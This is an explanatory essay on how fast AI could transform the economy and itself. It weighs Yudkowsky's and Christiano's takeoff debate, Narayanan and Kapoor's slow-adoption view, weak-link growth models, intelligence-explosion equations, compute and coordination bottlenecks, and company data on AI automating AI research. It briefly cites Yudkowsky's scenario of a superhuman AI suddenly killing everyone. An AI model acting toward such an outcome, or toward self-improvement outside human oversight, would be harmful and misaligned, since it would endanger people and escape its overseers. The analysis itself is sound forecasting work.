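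Christiano answered that developers are trying to make AI useful at every stage, whereas evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful. Yudkowsky thought this missed the lesson. He argued that evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human with fairly few genetic changes, so there must be designs that a small change can make vastly more general. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but seriously lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. It narrows the question for AI to whether developers could overlook a change that simple and powerful for long. With so many teams looking, they probably couldn't overlook it for decades, but a few years seems possible.

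Language models have since given Christiano's view some support, because they were useful long before they could match people at most jobs. But this doesn't rule out a later threshold. Yudkowsky had already conceded in 2021 that GPT-3 might count as an intermediate stage, but didn't think it made much difference.

Some thresholds are legal. Yudkowsky noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time, because approval takes up the rest. Flawless translation wouldn't lift the restrictions on hiring foreigners. In his main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI suddenly kills everyone. His argument is a good objection to the four-year doubling test, which can be met only if firms adopt intermediate AI on a huge scale, but a weaker objection to the claim that intermediate AI will exist.

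Yudkowsky also returned to his nuclear comparison, in which a reaction that shrinks by 0.1% each generation dies out, while one that grows by 0.1% runs away. Crossing that threshold matters for AI too, but progress needn't suddenly speed up. If each model made its successor 1.001 times as good and each round took three months, AI would take more than 170 years to become twice as good. With a factor of 1.5, it would take about five months. Progress becomes abrupt only if the factor rises well above 1 in a short time, or if the rounds are very short.

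### The last tasks

The case for a soft takeoff is weakest when AI has automated nearly all research tasks. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks and only keeps pace with people, Davidson's formula makes research 1/(1 − *x*) times as fast. That is 1.25 times at 20%, twice at 50%, ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. AI could speed up research modestly for years and still leave people unprepared for the much larger speedup from automating the last few per cent of tasks.

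The range of human ability may also be narrow. Astral Codex Ten argues that in many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and that the distance from an expert to a top genius is shorter than the distance from a child to an expert. In chess and Go, AI went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few more years.

Takeoff will stay soft through this stretch only if something limits progress and is slow to fix. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* makes this point against people who expect smooth progress. They can argue that if any one ingredient were easy to improve, something else would become the limit, but that argument can't apply to every ingredient at once.

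The time it takes to train and release a model could limit the speed of takeoff. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) argues that, without new breakthroughs, language models will learn deep skills only as fast as developers release new versions, every few weeks or months, even though they produce text about 100 times faster than people. If so, language models could automate the whole process of training their successors without causing a takeoff.

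Delays in putting improvements to use would have a similar effect. Davidson's reviewer pointed out that progress can't keep accelerating without limit unless those delays shrink towards zero. If each round of improvement takes three months, there can be only four in a year, though four could be enough to cross the 10,000-fold gap in Davidson's model if each brought a tenfold improvement.

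## The case that adoption and slow tasks set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that most of the obstacles to using it lie outside the laboratory. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Their claim is about the speed of AI's impact, so it could be true even during a hard takeoff in capability, although they doubt there will be one.

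### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages: invention, which produces new AI methods; innovation, which turns the methods into products; adoption; and the slower reorganisation that follows. Narayanan applied these stages to programming in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Language models were the invention, and coding agents were the innovation that made them useful to programmers. Many programmers at first accepted almost any code the agents wrote, but later developed more careful ways of working.

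In the last stage, the whole industry would reorganise. Narayanan speculated that if agents could write ten-million-line programs without serious faults, teams might have software made for their own needs and no longer need software companies. Narayanan expects this stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even though programmers were among the first to adopt agents.

The stages also form a loop, because developers learn from how a product performs. A better self-driving car can drive in more realistic conditions, which gives its developers better data for building the next version. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. For cars it took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely let each new version drive vastly more than the last. If most advances in AI need this kind of experience, slow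 adoption will hold back capability as well as impact. AI research may be closer to chess than to driving, since a laboratory can write and test code without waiting for customers.

### Safety, organisations and law

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on safety comes from about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems rely on simple techniques that are decades old, partly because it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will fail. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

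Reliability is a problem in less dangerous work too. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and they are always the same tasks, a firm can safely give it those. If it instead fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that over the previous two years or so, the leading models had become much more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable.

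Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge. An AI may have to learn it separately in each firm, and firms may not want to share private data with an AI company. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Legal and institutional change can be slower still. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients.

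These obstacles vary a lot between fields, so we can infer little from hospitals and courts about how fast an advertising agency could change. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that, unlike with earlier technologies, an AI developer can make a new version available to everyone at once. They think this speeds up diffusion only slightly, because users still have to work out what to do with the new version.

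In a footnote to their 2025 guide to the argument, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Near the start of the 2026 keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct unless some future break, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's effects unlike those of past technologies. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. Self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence are four different achievements, and none guarantees the others.

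### Steam, electricity and computers

The historical argument rests mainly on general-purpose technologies, which affect most of the economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam power came only after 1830 (IMF 2025), about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much, and employers had to move workers into factories to get the full benefit.

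Electricity took nearly as long. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong dates the electric dynamo to the 1870s and says factories needed almost half a century to reorganise around it. The lag was nearly 40 years if counted from Thomas Edison's first central power station in 1882.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric power source, which saved them little. The large gains came when they realised that wires could carry power anywhere, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new ways of training and hiring, and a lot of trial and error across many industries.

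The length of the lag for computers depends on when one starts counting. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity did not surge until the late 1990s, about 45 years after the first commercial computers but only about 15 after the IBM PC.

Three technologies are a small sample, but they show that a useful machine can be on sale for decades before it changes the economy much. They are weaker evidence about how long AI will take, because AI runs largely on computers and networks that customers already have, and because people did all the redesigning in the earlier cases. An AI that was good at reorganising firms could shorten the redesigning, but workers would still have to learn the new arrangements and builders would still have to put up the new factories.

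### Weak links

Even if every firm adopted AI immediately, growth would still be held back by the tasks AI couldn't do, which economists call weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which tasks complement each other. For example, making a car takes both welding and safety testing, and extra welding can't make up for missing tests.

A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. For *n* equally important tasks, where *a* is the productivity of each, the standard formula is:

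output = [(*a*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + *a*ₙ^((σ−1)/σ)) ÷ *n*]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = ½, both exponents equal −1, and output is simply the harmonic mean of the productivities:

output = *n* ÷ (1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + … + 1/*a*ₙ)

In an economy with 100 tasks, each with a productivity of 1, output is 100 ÷ 100, or 1. If AI makes productivity infinite in 50 of the tasks, their terms in the denominator fall to zero. Output is then 100 ÷ 50, so it only doubles. If AI does the same for 95 tasks, output is 100 ÷ 5, a twentyfold increase.

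| Share of tasks AI makes free | Output, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of this gain appears well before the automated tasks are close to free. If AI makes half the tasks in this economy ten times as productive, output rises 1.8-fold. Even an AI vastly better than that at the same tasks could at most double output.

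In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix, a routine calculation on a table of numbers, almost instantly. People must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. But weak links may also make some dangers arrive sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help somebody hack the financial system while barely affecting economic growth.

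Jones and Tonetti also applied the idea to American economic history. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth from then to 2023 wouldn't have happened. Productivity grew because work moved from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity grew at least three percentage points a year faster. The 87% is a rough figure because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

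They then ran the model forward with a feedback loop in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This is not a forecast, but it shows that weak links delay an explosion in the model without preventing it.

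Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes that AI could advance rapidly and cause major changes while its effect on total growth stays fairly small for years, perhaps a couple of decades.

### How much is left, and for how long

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. But people on both sides use the same arithmetic. Davidson's formula for the speed of AI research, 1/(1 − *x*), gives the same figures as the table. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. Even if coding took no time, the whole job would therefore be at most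 1.5 times as fast.

Forecasters who believe in weak links still disagree about what share of tasks will be left over, and for how long. Suppose one expects AI to make 70% of tasks free over thirty years and another expects it to make 95% free within five. With the harmonic mean, output rises about 3.3-fold in the first forecast, which adds roughly 4% a year to growth. In the second, it rises twentyfold, or about 82% a year.

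In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. One reason for the difference is that the blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows.

There are good reasons to expect that some tasks will stay slow or still need people. Some work has to wait for a patient's body to respond to a drug, and some needs a person's signature. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when a machine makes a task cheap, the task's economic value falls and people turn to other work, some of it new. People could therefore still have jobs even if AI did everything they do today.

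However, AI may not need to do a slow task the way people do. Jones and Tonetti treat a new method as an improvement in an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a tractor. If AI found a reliable way to predict a drug's side effects, for example, some trials might become shorter or unnecessary. As in AI research, the last few per cent of automation matter a great deal, because going from 95% to 97.5% doubles output.

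Past automation can't settle this, because no earlier machine could learn most of the remaining tasks. The weak-link argument is therefore strong against the claim that AI will transform the economy as soon as it can do most intellectual work, but much weaker against the same claim about AI that can do nearly all work, including physical tasks.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines weak links with rapid AI progress. It has three parts:

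- The AI development module converts investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute.
- The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each.
- The economic module calculates output and how much of it goes back into AI and other equipment.

More output pays for more computing, which automates more tasks and raises output again. But tasks complement each other, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, so the tasks that still need people limit the gains.

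How much automation raises total labour input depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. Suppose σ is ½ and AI makes 30% of tasks free. If the displaced workers leave the workforce, total labour input rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets about 1.4 times as many people, and total labour input roughly doubles. Users of GATE can choose either extreme, and the default is that all displaced workers move immediately.

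GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive. For ordinary equipment and buildings, the cost is:

spending = capital added + *a* × (capital added)² ÷ (2 × existing capital)

Here *a* is roughly the number of years the economy needs to double its capital without serious extra cost. If *a* is 2, adding 10% to the capital stock in a year costs 10% more than the normal price, and doubling the stock in a year costs twice the normal price. Adding computing hardware quickly carries a similar extra cost.

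Epoch's main result is that automating about 30% of tasks could be enough to push growth above 20% a year. This is compatible with the table because a growth rate depends on how quickly the change happens. In the example above, 30% automation doubled labour input. Labour input grows by almost 20% a year if that doubling takes four years, but by less than 4% a year if it takes twenty. The economy also needs more equipment and buildings to turn the extra labour into output, so the adjustment costs of adding them matter.

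Several other assumptions in GATE favour fast growth. It assumes a planner who invests whatever amount is best for society and, by default, foresees how AI will develop. AI can take over a task as soon as there is enough computing power, and the model doesn't distinguish manual tasks from intellectual ones. However, GATE may understate growth because it leaves out any gains from using AI to invent better products and production methods outside AI itself.

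GATE's adjustment costs apply to building things quickly. They don't cover the time a hospital needs to trust an AI, retrain its staff and get permission to use it, and delays like these are most of what Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about. GATE therefore gives a better idea of how fast an economy could grow if everyone were eager to automate than of how fast the real economy will grow.

### New machines or new workers

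People who expect rapid adoption often reply that firms could take on AI able to do a whole job much as they take on new employees. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electric motors, but a firm can hire an accountant without rebuilding its offices. The accountant reads the instructions, uses the existing software, attends meetings and asks colleagues for help. An AI that could do all this would need no special product and little reorganisation, and the firm could start a thousand copies on the same day. If established firms were too slow to adopt AI workers, new firms could use them from the start and take their customers.

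Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped electricity would be a "drop-in replacement" for steam, and it wasn't. A firm can trust an experienced accountant to produce work of steady quality, notice most mistakes and take responsibility for the result. Narayanan thinks that with today's AI, a firm can have at most two of three things: a general-purpose agent, high-stakes work and full automation. So the AI is more like a crane, which lifts heavy loads while a person controls it.

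The comparison with steam doesn't fully answer the objection. Electric motors disappointed their first buyers because factories were designed for steam engines. An AI that worked like a person would fit into offices without much rebuilding, because offices are already designed for people. Firms could get cheap labour first and reorganise later for larger gains.

But the reply assumes an AI with all of an employee's useful qualities, including reliability, judgement and the ability to pick up unwritten rules. If developers can produce those qualities in the laboratory, many of the organisational delays disappear and the historical lags become a poor guide. Otherwise, Narayanan and Kapoor's slow loop of use and correction still applies.

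Some limits would remain even then. Where the law requires a licensed doctor, software that behaves like one would not qualify. Extra AI workers, like extra human staff, would help only until something else ran short, such as patients for a drug trial.

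## Whether AI can speed up AI research without more chips

AI research can proceed without patient trials or a licence. Developers can use a better model for this research as soon as its training ends, whereas better chips take years to reach a data centre. The quickest route to a hard takeoff would therefore be a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software so fast that progress accelerates sharply on existing chips.

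Good and Yudkowsky expected this feedback to be strong, but they didn't measure it. Researchers now use an equation from the economics of innovation, which reduces much of the question to comparing two numbers.

### The feedback equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation equivalent to this one:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

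*A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves. If β is 0.4, the same team's growth rate falls by about a quarter each time software doubles in quality.

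While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so progress slows unless companies keep hiring. That changes once AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. With a new constant *k*, the equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving by the same percentage each year, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

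If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and each doubling of software quality takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes about three and a half, and the infinite series of doublings takes 4 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months, in total. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the previous one.

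| Improvement in software | Time if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Time if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 15 months | 27 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 23 months | 6.7 years |
| About 1-million-fold (20 doublings) | 29 months | 34 years |

Taken literally, the middle column implies infinitely good software after 31 months, which nobody expects. Software will eventually approach physical limits, and r must fall below 1 before then, but we don't know how many doublings can happen first.

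The equation also treats better software mainly as a way to run more researchers. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. A developer could instead use the gains to train a smarter model. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for that case only by assuming that smarter AI is worth proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". If even a huge number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, that assumption understates the feedback.

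### Estimates of r

Past growth rates provide an estimate of r. If software quality and the research workforce have both grown at steady percentage rates, the help from new researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of the workforce. For example, if software quality doubled three times while the workforce doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

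In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill made such estimates for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, all of which imply acceleration. But the 90% credible intervals, which should each contain the true value with 90% probability, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a slowdown.

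The data behind these estimates of r are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. The estimates use improvements in training efficiency, but how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run depends on the efficiency of running models. Most also leave out gains from refining models after their main training, so the true r could be higher.

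The most worrying problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Some apparent software progress may have worked only because training runs were getting larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only until they catch up with the computing power available for training. If computing power then stops growing, AI capability stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. Real progress is unlikely to be that restricted, but any such effect would make r lower with a fixed supply of chips than it was in the past.

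Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculated that progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That calculation also depends on the difference λ − β, which determines how quickly progress accelerates, while r, the ratio λ/β, determines whether it accelerates at all. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. The historical evidence therefore suggests that acceleration after full automation is somewhat more likely than not, but it is little help in judging whether the acceleration would be fast enough for a hard takeoff.

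### Experiments that need more computing

The equation leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. A thousand new AI researchers may have plenty of ideas but no chips to test them on. How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case:

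- If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing by designing and choosing experiments more carefully, and r still has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research. If that weight is a third, a λ of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2, and the worked example slows down instead of speeding up.
- If σ is below 1, computing eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

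They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing is a good substitute for researchers, the companies should have shifted strongly towards it, and they did. The estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing per employee.

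But this version treats a given amount of computing as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best models, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu's other version therefore counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. These experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

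So the same data support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, although they were trying to measure the effect of that number. Calculating computing prices differently also lowers the favourable estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

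Even if σ is below 1, the limit on the speed-up might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson finds that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, fitting a decade of progress into four months. But the result is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 32-fold at σ = 0.83, fourfold at σ = 0.67 and twofold at σ = 0.5.

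One way around the limit is to run small experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models. Removing the limit would require AI to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, because a one-time gain would only raise it.

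### Too many researchers at once

When λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but a large enough workforce could still speed up progress by any amount. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's research would take just over two hours.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that extrapolating this far is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it. Likewise, many steps in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one.

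Coordination is another limit. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from each other's results. AI copies can pool what they learn, so they should coordinate more easily than people, but identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

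In Trammell's model, research is limited by either the number of researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, such as tools that coordinate teams of AI agents, whichever is scarcer. If this technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual equation still holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

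In the original worked example, a tenfold improvement in software gives ten times as many useful researchers, and the limit comes after 31 months. If coordination problems reduce that to 6.3 times as many, the limit comes after about 74 months. If they reduce it to 4.6 times as many, software keeps doubling every four months and progress never speeds up.

Nobody has good estimates of how fast coordination tools improve. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, estimates that assume a workforce millions of times larger are least reliable where they predict the fastest progress.

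### The time each round takes

The equation also assumes that AI researchers benefit from every improvement immediately, but in practice many improvements have to wait for the next model. Ord calls the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once the generation time, and shows that it can completely change the shape of an explosion.

Ord's analysis uses the exponent *s* = 1 + λ − β, which describes how the absolute improvement per month depends on software quality. (Ord calls it r, but it isn't the ratio λ/β.) In the worked example, *s* is 1.2. In continuous time, quality becomes infinite in finite time whenever *s* is above 1. This can't happen with a fixed generation time, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

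Suppose a new model arrives every three months. During each training run, the existing AI researchers keep finding improvements, which get harder to find as before, but the researchers themselves don't get any better or more numerous until the new model is ready. With the same starting speed as before, each round then gives:

new *A* = old *A* × (1 + 0.194 × old *A*^0.2)^2.5

| Months since full automation | Improvements take effect at once | New model every three months | Steady doubling every four months |
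|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 18 | 79-fold | 29-fold | 23-fold |
| 24 | 1,800-fold | 170-fold | 64-fold |
| 30 | 48-million-fold | 1,800-fold | 180-fold |
| 36 | No finite value | 59,000-fold | 510-fold |

Progress still accelerates when each round takes three months. Software improves by a little over half in the first round and sevenfold in the twelfth. But after 30 months, the software is tens of thousands of times less advanced than the equation without delays predicts.

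The infinite limit returns only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first round took three months and each later round took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many would fit into 30 months. Ord considers it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out.

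According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of that delay by repeatedly refining the same model. They could also use better methods to shorten training, but they couldn't use the same efficiency gains to train a better model. A method that makes training ten times as efficient can produce the same model in about nine days or a much better one in three months.

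If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, Ord finds it plausible that each would still improve AI by a fixed percentage. Progress in an explosion might then accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once they could get no shorter, and level off as software approached its limits. This could still be a hard takeoff, since even a one-time tenfold speedup in research from AI would bring a decade of progress each year.

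### Parts that AI can't speed up

An acceleration could also end early because AI improves only some parts of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Total training efficiency can at most double, however efficient that process becomes. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program runs chips at half their theoretical speed, for instance, running them at full speed only doubles the program's speed.

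AI is likely to help most with work a computer can check, such as making code run faster. It may help less with deciding which new model design to try, because testing a design properly can take a large training run. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving AI software before it becomes much better at work with no clear measure of success.

Data could have the same effect. AI can learn to write code or do mathematics by attempting problems and checking the answers, and AI researchers can run their own experiments. In a field like biology, feedback is slower and more expensive. So a software explosion could produce superhuman programmers and mathematicians while progress elsewhere stayed closer to its old pace, which would be a takeoff in some abilities without AI yet being far beyond people in general.

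### Adding better chips to the loop

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett that automating AI research by itself probably won't accelerate AI progress. But AI can also work on chip design and in the wider economy, and any better chips or extra money that resulted would help AI research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops in one model, where two loops can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and each doubling of research labour eventually brings 0.7 of a doubling in software quality and 0.7 of a doubling in chip quality. Software progress alone would slow down, since r is only 0.7. But better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers,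 so together they bring 1.4 doublings of research labour for each one that went in, and progress accelerates.

The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more computing and research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four economists report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. A task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as a task in producing ordinary goods and services, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

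These thresholds are surprisingly low because the calculation sets σ at 1, so slow human tasks never become a hard limit. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues think such limits are important, but show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They note that an explosion could take many decades when the feedback is barely above the threshold, so the 13% figure does not imply rapid change.

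The hardware loop is also too slow to speed up a takeoff lasting a few months by much. It matters more if software progress stalls for lack of computing power, because better chips could then restart it.

### How close AI is to the threshold

Most of these calculations assume that AI has already taken over software research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's partial automation is already strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more staff or computing. In their model, this happens if the following product is greater than 1:

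return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra AI capability from better software

They set the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. A 2.7-fold improvement in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

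Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own.

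This result is sensitive to the estimated return to research, which relies on a 2024 estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold annual cut. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster too, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

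The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, summarised it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They discuss several reasons why it might fade, including shortages of data and computing, but don't find the evidence for any overwhelming.

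### What the companies measure

AI companies have published a lot of evidence that AI now does much of their technical work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Citing a later Anthropic publication, Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

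They also cite OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 account of work inside the company, as evidence that the best AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. But GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish.

Controlled tests show rapid improvement too. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

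In another project, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

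AI is also getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and asked various models what to do next. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's choice above the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. The improvement is more informative than the 64% itself. Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than its researchers.

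None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. AI's share of code, for example, can rise without saving anyone time. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 400 more, AI writes 80% of the code, but the engineer hasn't saved any time, and the extra lines may not matter much. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

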